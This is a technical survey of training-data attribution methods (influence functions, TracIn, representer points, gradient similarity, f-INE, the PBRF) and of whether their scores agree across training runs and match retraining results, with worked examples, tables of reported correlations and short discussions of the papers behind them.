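All three inputs activate the unit. If $h_i$ is the hidden unit's output for input $i$, the dot product of the two loss gradients under squared loss is

$$r_ir_t\big(h_ih_t+v^2\,x_i^\top x_t\big).$$

The first term comes from the outgoing weight and the second from the incoming weights. Doubling the hidden output multiplies the first term by 4, and halving $v$ divides the second by 4.

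| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | $2+0=2$ | $8+0=8$ |
| Example 2 | $-(1-5)=4$ | $-(4-1.25)=-2.75$ |

Example 2 is more helpful than example 1 in the original network but harmful in the rescaled one. The ranking also reverses under cosine similarity, which gives examples 1 and 2 scores of 0.27 and 0.49 in the original network but 0.84 and −0.47 in the rescaled one. This happens even though the two networks make identical predictions and their hidden layers, which differ only by a uniform factor of 2, have a CKA of exactly 1, the highest possible similarity.

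Rescaling the parameters can leave the loss unchanged, so the loss is flat along some direction and the Hessian has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives such degenerate loss landscapes as a reason why classical influence functions break down in deep networks. If the inverse existed at a minimum of the loss, exact influence scores would not depend on the scaling, because the change in the inverse Hessian would cancel the change in the gradients. Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but it adds the same constant for every parameter whatever its scale, so the scores still depend on the scaling. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which measure a parameter change by its effect on the model's output, would remove this dependence.

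### When influence scores must agree

Some conditions do guarantee equal scores. The simplest set applies to influence computed on a linear last layer with squared loss:

- The models have the same residuals on the training examples and on the test example.
- A single rotation or reflection $Q$ turns one model's last-layer features into the other's, for all of these inputs.
- The analyst uses the same damping constant for both.

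The proof is short. Write $g_i$ and $g_t$ for model $A$'s gradients on the training and test examples, and $H$ for its Hessian. With equal residuals, model $B$'s gradients are $Q^\top g_i$ and $Q^\top g_t$, and its Hessian is $Q^\top HQ$. Since $Q^\top Q=I$, the damping term can also be written $\lambda I=Q^\top(\lambda I)Q$, and every $Q$ cancels:

$$(Q^\top g_t)^\top\big(Q^\top HQ+\lambda I\big)^{-1}Q^\top g_i=g_t^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i.$$

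The same argument covers gradient dot products and classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss. A classifier's last-layer gradient combines its features with the difference between its predicted probabilities and the true label, and the last-layer Hessian depends only on the features and those probabilities. For two classifiers to have the same residuals, they must therefore predict the same probabilities, not just the same class. If one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.999, both predict the correct class, but the first model's residual on that class is ten times larger. If such ratios vary between training examples, the rankings can differ even when the features are identical.

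If two models assign exactly equal probabilities and satisfy the diversity condition, the identifiability theorem guarantees only that an invertible linear map relates their representations. That map need not be a rotation and may stretch some directions more than others. Undamped scores stay the same under such a map if the Hessian is invertible, because the changes in the gradients and the Hessian cancel. Damped scores generally change, because the term $\lambda I$ stays fixed while the gradients and the Hessian change.

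Even uniform scaling of the features can change influence. Multiplying all the features of model $A$ from the worked example by 10 and dividing its last-layer weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, and the CKA between the original and the rescaled copy is 1. But a damping constant of 1 now has the effect that 0.01 had before, and the influence correlation between the two models is 0.73. Multiplying the damping constant by 100 for the rescaled copy would restore perfect agreement.

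When influence scores are computed from all the parameters instead of only the last layer, similar last-layer features do not guarantee that two models' scores agree, because the gradients also depend on every earlier layer. Agreement is still certain if the models differ only in the order of their hidden units. Reordering the units shuffles the entries of each gradient and the rows and columns of the Hessian in the same way, so every score stays the same.

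Real networks meet these conditions at best approximately, and damping limits the effect of any deviation. If two Hessians without negative eigenvalues differ by a matrix with spectral norm $\delta$, then their inverses with damping $\lambda$ differ by at most $\delta/\lambda^2$ in the same norm. For $\delta=0.001$, this limit is 0.001 when the damping is 1, but 10 when the damping is 0.01. With little damping, even a tiny difference between two models' Hessians can therefore change the influence scores substantially.

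## Experiments that change only the randomness of training

Small differences between two models can in principle change influence scores a lot. To find out how often ordinary training produces such differences, researchers train the same network several times, changing only a random choice such as the initial weights, and compare the scores from each run. The correlations between runs range from almost zero to above 0.9, depending mainly on the attribution method.

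### Small networks trained on two characters

Karthikeyan and Søgaard ran an early experiment of this kind in 2021. They trained small convolutional networks on two tasks: telling 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and As from Bs in CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. Accuracy was between 0.95 and 1.0, so any two networks agreed on at least 90 per cent of the test images. Each correlation below is an average over test images and over pairs drawn from four seeds.

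They compared seven measures: leave-one-out retraining, influence functions, the two kinds of gradient similarity, two versions of TracIn, and a representer method. TracIn tracks the test loss during training. Its ideal version credits each training image with the change in test loss at the step that used it, and its checkpoint version approximates this by adding up gradient dot products at saved checkpoints. The representer method, from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), expresses a network's output on a test image as a sum of contributions from the training images.

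With only the initial weights changed, the results on MNIST were:

| Method | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Overlap of top 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.014 | 26% |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.037 | 19% |
| TracIn, ideal | 0.574 | 0.693 | 55% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.830 | 56% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.664 | 59% |
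| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.906 | 62% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.867 | 55% |

Influence functions and the gradient dot product use the same gradients from the same networks and differ only in the inverse Hessian, yet the correlation is 0.023 with it and 0.782 without it. This matches the worked example above, where the undamped inverse Hessian amplified directions that the models did not share. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly, so approximation error does not explain the low correlation. More damping might have raised the correlation, though, given how much their scores changed with the damping constant.

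Damping cannot explain the result for leave-one-out retraining, because it doesn't use a Hessian. But removing one of 1,000 training images barely changes the loss of a network that already classifies nearly everything correctly, so small random differences between training runs could easily be larger than the effect of removing the image.

The top-decile overlap for influence functions is 26 per cent, well above the 10 per cent expected by chance, even though the correlation is close to zero. This may be because the same high-loss images get extreme scores in every network, but with a sign that varies from run to run. The near-zero average could also combine test images with very different correlations. If half the test images had a correlation of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the mean would be zero but many of the individual lists would overlap heavily. The published averages are not enough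 to distinguish between these explanations.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard then kept the initial weights fixed and changed either the order of the training data or the batch size, which is the number of images in each training step. These are the Pearson correlations, together with those for changed initial weights on CoMNIST:

| Method | MNIST, order | MNIST, batch size | CoMNIST, initial weights | CoMNIST, order | CoMNIST, batch size |
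|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.112 | 0.147 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| TracIn, ideal | 0.354 | – | 0.351 | 0.210 | – |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.791 | 0.826 | 0.819 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.933 | 0.901 | 0.617 | 0.645 | 0.676 |
| Representer points | 0.972 | 0.936 | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.693 |
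| Gradient cosine | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.931 | 0.968 |

For influence functions, the correlation between networks never exceeded 0.071, so even networks with identical initial weights gave unrelated scores. A second experiment showed that this was not due to an unlucky choice of four seeds. Across 50 pairs of networks that differed in both initial weights and data order, the average correlation was 0.008 on MNIST and 0.001 on CoMNIST.

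The ideal version of TracIn is more sensitive to data order than the checkpoint version. If the network learns the same thing from two images, the one that comes first reduces the loss more, so the ideal version assigns it most of the credit. The checkpoint version uses the network's state only after each full pass through the data, when the network has trained on both images.

### Does the agreement come from similar features or shared labels?

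The figure for representer points could help to fill a gap in this experiment. Karthikeyan and Søgaard did not report CKA or any other direct measure of representational similarity. But the representer score for training image $i$ and test image $t$ is

$$s(i,t)=\alpha_i\,f(x_i)^\top f(x_t),$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of features in the last hidden layer, and the weight $\alpha_i$ depends on how the loss on image $i$ responds to the network's output. If two networks agree on these scores at 0.862, perhaps their features are similar too. That would make them an example of the puzzle: accurate networks with similar last-layer features whose influence functions disagree.

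However, shared labels could produce much of this agreement on their own. When there are two classes, the loss depends only on the difference $d(x)$ between the two class outputs. The gradient on a training image is therefore $r_i\nabla d(x_i)$, where the sign of the residual $r_i$ depends only on the image's label. Hence

$$\text{gradient cosine}(i,t)=\pm\cos\big(\nabla d(x_i),\nabla d(x_t)\big),$$

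with a plus sign when the labels match and a minus sign when they differ. If the cosine on the right is always positive, every network gives positive scores to images of the test image's class and negative scores to the rest. The same holds for representer scores if the features are never negative, as they are after a ReLU.

Suppose two networks separate the classes in this way but rank the images within each class in unrelated orders. With two classes of equal size, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.75. The top-decile overlap would be 20 per cent, because the top tenth of both lists would come from the same half of the data. The Pearson correlation could be even higher. If the standard deviation of scores within each class were about a fifth of the class's average magnitude, class labels alone would produce a correlation of about 0.955, matching the figure for gradient cosine.

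The size of this effect depends on the number of classes. If a share $q$ of the training images has the test image's label, the Spearman correlation from labels alone is $3q(1-q)$, which is 0.75 for two equal classes and 0.27 for ten. A high correlation is therefore less impressive with two classes than with ten.

Labels alone still do not explain the MNIST results. Representer points had a Spearman correlation of 0.906 and an overlap of 62 per cent, and gradient cosine had 0.867 and 55 per cent. Under the assumptions above, the Spearman correlation equals $0.75+0.25\rho_w$, where $\rho_w$ is the average rank correlation within a class, so $\rho_w$ is about 0.62 for representer points and 0.47 for gradient cosine. On CoMNIST, $\rho_w$ for gradient cosine is only about 0.30, despite a Pearson correlation of 0.963. These are rough estimates, since the classes may not separate completely. The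 gradient dot product's Spearman correlation on MNIST is 0.664, below the 0.75 that complete separation alone would give.

For representer points, even the agreement within a class may have little to do with features. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner report that, for a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, four test images of one predicted class had the same three top training images, in the same order. They found that the training image's own loss gradient dominated the score, so the test image's features hardly affected the ranking. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) also concludes that gradient-based estimators tend to favour the training examples with the largest losses. If the same training images have large losses in two networks, the networks' representer scores will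 be similar even if their features differ.

The 0.862 is therefore weak evidence of similar features. Gradient cosine is more informative because it removes the gradient's length and, with it, the size of the loss. Its estimated within-class correlation of 0.47 suggests that the MNIST networks relate individual images to one another in partly similar ways. But gradient cosine uses the whole network's gradients, so it does not isolate the last layer's features.

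*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly how far attribution scores follow labels, by checking whether the top-scoring training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the test example. For small convolutional networks on ten-class MNIST and CIFAR-10, the classes matched 99 per cent of the time with gradient cosine. With influence functions they matched 9 and 10 per cent of the time, about what random choice would give. Under influence functions, a few training images with unusually large gradients repeatedly scored highest, whatever the class of the test image.

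In a second test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two larger ones and trained models on the merged labels. They checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same original class as the test example. With gradient cosine, it did about 75 per cent of the time on average. With only the part of gradient cosine that comes from the residuals, which carries the label information, the success rate was around chance. So gradient cosine contains information about individual examples beyond the labels used in training.

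Influence functions contain the same residuals, but the labels don't make them agree in the same way. The inverse Hessian changes the comparison between $\nabla d(x_i)$ and $\nabla d(x_t)$, and the result can be negative even for two images of the same class. If its sign varies from one network to the next, the constant sign of the labels no longer produces agreement. Influence can still follow class, as in Hanawa and colleagues' tests, where influence functions found an example of the right class 86 per cent of the time for a logistic regression that sorted questions by type. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* also reports that influence values on CIFAR-10 revealed the class of each training image.

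Karthikeyan and Søgaard object to judging quality by such tests, because an example from another class can be influential by providing a contrast. The test results still show that part of the gap between 0.023 and 0.955 comes from how strongly each method's scores follow the labels. The gap therefore overstates how much better gradient cosine reproduces the ranking of individual images.

### Comparing an example's effect with the noise between runs

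A correlation summarises a whole list of scores, so it cannot show whether some individual scores are reliable. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, looked at each pair of a training example and a test example separately. In their Bayesian framing, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models instead of a single model, and each training run is a sample from it. The influence of training example $z_j$ on test example $z$ is then a random variable,

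$$\tau(z_j,z)=L(z,\theta_{\setminus j})-L(z,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ comes from a run on the full data and $\theta_{\setminus j}$ from a run without $z_j$.

To sample this variable, they trained a network ten times on the full data and ten times without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. This gave 50 models trained on all the images and 50 trained without each one. Because the method takes thousands of training runs, they used very small datasets. One had 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 900 test images, which makes 135,000 training-test pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, which makes 250,000 pairs.

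For each pair, Nguyen and colleagues used a Student's t-test of the hypothesis that the average influence is zero. A high p-value means that the average is small compared with the noise. They applied the same test to the estimates from influence functions and gradient similarity. These are the average p-values for a two-layer convolutional network:

| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
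|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, batch composition | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batch composition | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Noise was greater when the initial weights varied than when only the batch composition did. On MNIST with fixed initial weights, most training images had a detectable effect on most test images. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* found a related pattern in accuracy. Changing the initial weights often made the models' accuracies vary more than shuffling the data or changing the dropout did, so fewer models qualified for the Rashomon set.

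Gradient cosine has much lower p-values than leave-one-out retraining, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident. The label effect may explain the low p-values. If the cosine between two images is positive in every run because they share a label, it will pass a test for a non-zero average, even if its exact value or rank changes from run to run.

The p-values also need some care, because the test's measure of noise includes differences in loss between runs as well as differences in influence. In the experiment on initial weights, runs with and without an image share the same starting points, but the variance formula compares every run with the image to every run without it, including those with different starting points. Suppose that deleting an image always raises the test loss by 0.01 when the starting point stays the same, while the loss varies between starting points with a standard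 deviation of 0.1. Although the effect is constant, the mismatched comparisons would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, fourteen times the effect.

In a well-calibrated test, p-values for images with no effect should average about 0.5. Some of the averages here are well above that, which suggests the test is not well calibrated. Comparing these averages across conditions is safer than treating any one of them as a literal probability.

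Nguyen and colleagues also varied the model. With fixed initial weights and varying batches on MNIST, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.025 for the two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The number of trainable parameters cannot explain the rise, because they fine-tuned the transformer by training only small added matrices, which left it with slightly fewer trainable parameters than the three-layer network (about 598,000 against 620,000). The transformer is larger overall, but it also differs in architecture and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. On CIFAR-10 the increase was much smaller, from 0.623 to 0.687 and then 0.777.

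The effect of dataset size was less regular. The noise first increased and then decreased as the training set grew. The paper attributes the increase to the larger number of possible batches. In the larger datasets, each image had so little influence that the variation between runs was also small.

For the two-layer network on MNIST, none of the estimators' scores, averaged over runs, correlated with the average leave-one-out effect measured by retraining. They correlated much better with the effect of one additional training step on the example. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the estimators describe a small local change to a finished model, whereas removing an example from the start can change the whole course of training.

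The estimators did better at showing which pairs were noisy. For all of them except gradient cosine, the spread of scores correlated well with the spread of leave-one-out effects. Low-noise pairs were uncommon in many settings but appeared in most experiments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for these pairs. Influence scores would then be useful for some predictions even when the average correlation between two runs is low, but finding low-noise pairs requires training the model more than once.

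### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues build training noise into the definition of influence. They define an example's influence as how well one could tell from the results of training whether the training data included it.

The average effect of removing a training example can hide differences between training runs that matter. Suppose removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both average 0.1 points, but the first removal is better for someone who will train only once, and the second is better for someone who will train many times and keep the best model.

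Formally, they compare two distributions of a test statistic, one from training with the example and one from training without it. Any rule for telling them apart has two error rates. The rule wrongly concludes that the example was absent with probability $\alpha$, and wrongly concludes that it was present with probability $\beta$. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between their means is

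$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. When both error rates are 50 per cent, the rule is no better than guessing and $\mu$ is 0. When both are 16 per cent, $\mu$ is about 2. Panda and colleagues prove that a long sequence of similar training steps leads to this normal case in the limit, so one number can summarise the comparison.

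Estimating $\mu$ by repeated retraining would take a great deal of computation, so the f-INE algorithm collects its samples during a single run. After each pass through the data, it computes the average dot product between the test gradient and the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, then does the same for a batch that excludes the example. To reduce the correlation between successive samples, it subtracts a similar signal from a second network trained alongside the first. At the end, it tries every threshold for separating the two sets of samples and keeps the $\mu$ with the largest magnitude.

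Panda and colleagues first tested consistency by training a small MNIST network repeatedly with different data orders. They selected a set of influential examples after each run and measured the overlap between these sets. The sets from f-INE overlapped much more than those from influence functions, TracIn or TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients. In a separate demonstration, they swapped only the first two images of one class. The existing methods gave the same image a high score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second.

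They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions that included 50 biased examples about Joe Biden or about abortion. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, over three seeds. Averaged over the dataset, the coefficient of variation of each training example's scores (their standard deviation divided by the absolute value of their mean) was 64 per cent lower for f-INE. f-INE was also better at finding the biased examples. The 20 per cent of training examples with the highest f-INE scores contained more than 60 per cent of the biased Biden examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS.

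The coefficient of variation can fall by 64 per cent without any increase in influence correlation. It is very large when the mean is near zero, and adding 1 to every score would lower it without changing any ranking. Because f-INE keeps the largest $\mu$ it finds, its scores tend to lie further from zero. Panda and colleagues describe a biased instruction that scored 2.64 under f-INE and 0.04 under LESS. Some of the reduction could therefore come from larger means instead of closer agreement between seeds. The overlap of selected examples on MNIST is better evidence of agreement, but that experiment varied only the data order. Another way to deal with training noise is to consider many runs together, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* does.

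### Stable accuracy and stable scores

Some experiments find that the seed has little effect on how accurate influence scores are, but they don't measure whether two runs produce similar scores. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for two small MNIST networks, using the 40 most influential training examples for one test image. The correlation between the two varied little when the initial weights changed. *dattri* (2024), which introduces a software library for data attribution, reports a similar result for networks trained with five seeds. It measured how well the scores predict a model's behaviour after retraining on random subsets of the data, and the error bars were small except for methods that performed very poorly.

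Neither result implies that individual scores agree across seeds. For example, each run's scores could have a correlation of 0.3 with the same true influences, with unrelated errors in different runs. Every seed would then be equally accurate, but the scores from two runs would have a correlation of only $0.3\times0.3=0.09$.

More recent work has found much higher agreement between the scores themselves. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data trained on many artificial tasks. The stability of the task rankings across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for similarity of representations. Influence was the most stable measure here but the least stable in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment. Grouping the tasks by the process that generated them raised the figure for influence to 0.91, perhaps because tasks from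 one process can substitute for each other. These figures are not pure seed baselines, since checkpoints of a single run have much more in common than separate runs do. But seed baselines for language models in 2026 are also between about 0.75 and 0.85, so the near-zero correlations of 2021 are not typical of every model and estimator.

Recent work does not always find high agreement either. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and tries to identify which attempts taught it a particular behaviour. Across three seeds with identical settings, a score based on direction identified the relevant attempts better than chance on two seeds, and a score based only on magnitude did so on a different two. The models had also learned the behaviour to different degrees, with rates of 100, 40 and 70 per cent on 20 test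 prompts, so they were not equally good models. Some of the variation came from sampling the attempts rather than from training. When the experimenters generated new attempts from one of the trained models, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing seeds therefore requires repeated measurements on each model, to avoid mistaking sampling noise for a difference between models.

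Researchers also disagree about whether variation between seeds is a fault. Karthikeyan and Søgaard think influence scores are useful only if they are fairly independent of the initial weights, because otherwise nobody can predict the effect of removing an example and retraining. Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) argue instead, in *Responsibility*, that an explanation of a particular model should reflect how that model came about. Their method records how much each training example changed each weight during training. On MNIST with three seeds, it selected some of the same images every time and others that were unique to one seed, which they count as an advantage. Both positions are reasonable, because someone cleaning a dataset for future models needs scores that carry over to new runs, while someone investigating one model's mistake does not. But variation between seeds does not by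 itself show that a method describes each run correctly, because random scores would vary too.

### Predictions, representations and influence on the same models

A direct test of the puzzle would measure predictions, representations and influence on the same pairs of models, but researchers have mostly measured them separately. Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared influence between accurate networks but did not directly measure the networks' representations. Kornblith and colleagues compared representations across seeds but did not measure influence. Heljakka and colleagues compared representations with predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares predictions and feature attributions.

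Even if a set of networks has high average CKA and low average influence correlation, the pairs with the least similar influence might also have the least similar representations. Averages from separate experiments cannot rule this out. The worked example in the theory section proves that one pair of models can have both a high CKA and a low influence correlation, but these experiments do not establish how common such pairs are among trained networks.

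## Retraining tests: does the disagreement lie in the models or in the estimates?

Two models' influence scores could have a low correlation for three reasons. The models may really depend on different training examples. The influence function may estimate the effects badly, with errors that differ from model to model. Or removing one example may change a model less than the ordinary randomness of training does, so that there is hardly any stable effect to estimate. Retraining can help to tell these explanations apart, because they predict different results:

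| Explanation | Do scores match retraining of the same model? | Do retraining effects repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| The models depend on different examples | Yes | Yes for each model, but they differ between models |
| The estimator is wrong | No | Yes, and they may be similar in both models |
| Noise is larger than the effect | Only after averaging many runs | No |

Repeating a test for one model means fixing something that identifies it, such as its initial weights, and varying other random choices, such as data order. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's leave-one-out effects barely correlated even between networks that shared their initial weights. These effects were measured without an estimator, so estimator error cannot be the whole explanation, and noise would explain the result well. But more than one explanation can be true, and most retraining experiments have tested only whether the estimates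 are right.

### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi ran the best-known tests in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They trained a network, removed one training example, continued training from the final weights, and compared the actual change in test loss with the influence estimate.

The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because networks trained on it are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Deeper networks had more sharply curved losses, which may make the linear approximation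 behind influence functions less accurate.

The correlation also depended on the choice of examples. In a network with 2,600 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Those figures cover only the 100 training images with the highest influence scores, and agreement was much lower for images around the 30th percentile. An influence correlation between two models normally covers every training example, including the many with small and less reliable scores.

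For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used the 40 most influential training images for each test image. These are some of their Spearman correlations:

| Network and data | Highest-loss test image | Median-loss test image | Highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
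| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Weight decay usually helped, but ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did much better without it. Each figure is based on only 40 training images, so small differences between rows mean little.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. Two more passes through the training set, with nothing removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on another by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the estimates were wrong.

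*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier finding to a lack of statistical testing. However, they computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer. Fitting a last layer to fixed features is a convex problem no matter how many layers lie below it, so their design may have hidden an effect of depth. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their results agreed with the earlier ones. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply in larger networks.

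Epifano and colleagues also question the validation procedure. When they removed an image and continued training an MNIST network, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the network had left its minimum. The measured "true" effect would then include that movement. Basu and colleagues had checked the shortcut of continuing training and found that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations. Another objection is that Spearman's coefficient can be high even when the estimated and actual changes differ a lot, as in one case where it was about 0.85. But that flaw makes influence functions look better than they are, so it can't explain the low correlations.

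### What an influence function estimates in a trained network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the discrepancy apart instead of measuring it as a whole. They split the difference between leave-one-out retraining and an influence estimate into five terms:

1. The warm-start gap. Leave-one-out retraining starts from the initial weights, but the influence function describes a small move away from the trained weights. In a loss with many minima, these can lead to different places.
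2. The proximity gap. Real retraining does not include damping's penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
3. The non-convergence gap. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, further training changes the weights even when the dataset stays the same.
4. Linearisation error. The formula replaces the model's curved response to a deletion with a straight line.
5. Solver error. Programs usually compute the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

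A "gap" here is a difference between two quantities that someone might reasonably want to know, such as the effect of retraining from scratch and the effect of a small adjustment to a finished model. Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in the calculation itself.

Bae and colleagues measured the terms by retraining networks with objectives that changed one assumption at a time and comparing the networks' outputs on the training data. They did this for 20 random deletions in each setting, on tasks from regression to language modelling. In neural networks, the three gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy, while the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller.

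The one-parameter model from the background section shows why the non-convergence gap matters. Its data are 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the best fit is 6. Suppose training stopped early, at 5. Deleting the 12 and continuing training to convergence moves the parameter to 4, a shift of −1. Without the deletion, finishing training would have moved it by +1, so the deletion's own effect is −2. The influence function, computed at 5, gives −1.75, which is closer to that effect than the supposedly true retraining result of −1.

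After removing the three gaps, what remains is a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the deletion of example $z$, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_s$ denotes the trained weights and $f(\theta,x_i)$ the model's output on training input $x_i$. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, using a Bregman divergence $D_i$ to measure how far each new output is from the output at $\theta_s$. For squared loss, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the two outputs. For cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the weights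 near $\theta_s$.

Without the second term, the minimum is $\theta_s$, wherever training stopped. The PBRF therefore describes how a finished model changes when it has to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions as steady as possible. In the one-parameter example, with no damping, the PBRF gives a shift of −2.33. The influence function gives −1.75, and the difference is the linearisation error.

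Bae and colleagues then compared influence estimates on MNIST with three kinds of measured effect. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Network | Retraining from initial weights | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

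With so few deletions, the retraining correlations are rough, and one extreme example can dominate them. The perceptron's correlation is −0.55, for example, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.01. The match with the PBRF is much clearer, although LeNet's Spearman correlation there is only 0.52.

How much this match proves is debatable. The influence function is by construction a linear approximation to the PBRF, so a high correlation shows that the approximation works for single deletions, but not that the PBRF predicts the result of training without the example. A model that unlearns an example may differ a lot from one that never learned it. Bae and colleagues reply that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than being fragile, and that many of their uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need exact retraining effects.

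### Two accurate scores can still disagree

If that account is right, a low influence correlation does not necessarily mean that either model's scores are wrong. The PBRF keeps each model near its own weights, so the scores of models $A$ and $B$ describe different neighbourhoods of the loss.

If the two models have identical outputs on every training example, the first two terms of the PBRF have the same value in both models for any given change in outputs. The models can still differ in which outputs change together. Lowering model $A$'s confidence on a training photograph of a truck might also lower its confidence on a test photograph, because it uses the same features for both. In model $B$, lowering the confidence on the same training photograph might hardly affect the test photograph. The worked example in the theory section has this structure, with private features that play no part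 in the predictions.

The correlations with the PBRF limit how much of the disagreement can come from estimation error. Suppose that each model's influence scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with its own PBRF effects, while the two models' influence scores are uncorrelated with each other. By the geometry of correlations, the two sets of PBRF effects can then have a correlation of at most 0.39, so most of the disagreement would have to lie in the models. With 0.81 in place of 0.98, as for ResNet-20, the limit rises to 0.95, and estimation error could account for nearly all of the disagreement. The argument therefore works only where influence scores match the PBRF very closely, and applying it to a pair of seeds requires computing the PBRF for both networks.

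The disagreement would still be local. The two models might respond differently to a small adjustment now, but retraining without the example might give the same average result from either model's initial weights.

### When either of two examples is enough

Redundant training data can also make single-example effects small and unstable. Suppose a model answers a question correctly if its training data includes either of two near-duplicates. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the corresponding example is present and 0 when it is absent. The outcome is

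$$v=a+b-ab.$$

With both examples present, $v=1$. Removing either one leaves $v$ at 1, so leave-one-out retraining assigns each an influence of zero, but removing both lowers $v$ to 0. Adding a fixed score for each example cannot reproduce these values, because each example's effect depends on whether the other is present.

In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) extended this formula to larger sets of interchangeable data and tested its consequences. They divided the training data for a reasoning task into 24 groups, several of which taught the same arithmetic relation, and trained a separate transformer on each of many combinations of groups. They then fitted models to predict the outcomes of untried combinations. After 1,024 combinations, the normalised squared error was 0.669 for a linear model with one fixed score per group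 and 0.071 for a model that allowed for interactions; always predicting the average would give about 1. In predicting the effect of removing every group that taught one relation, the typical error was 2.74 for fixed scores and 1.40 for the interaction model.

Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain strong interactions. On AG News, an ordinary text-classification dataset, the advantage was small and simpler models often did better, so redundancy may matter less in many real datasets.

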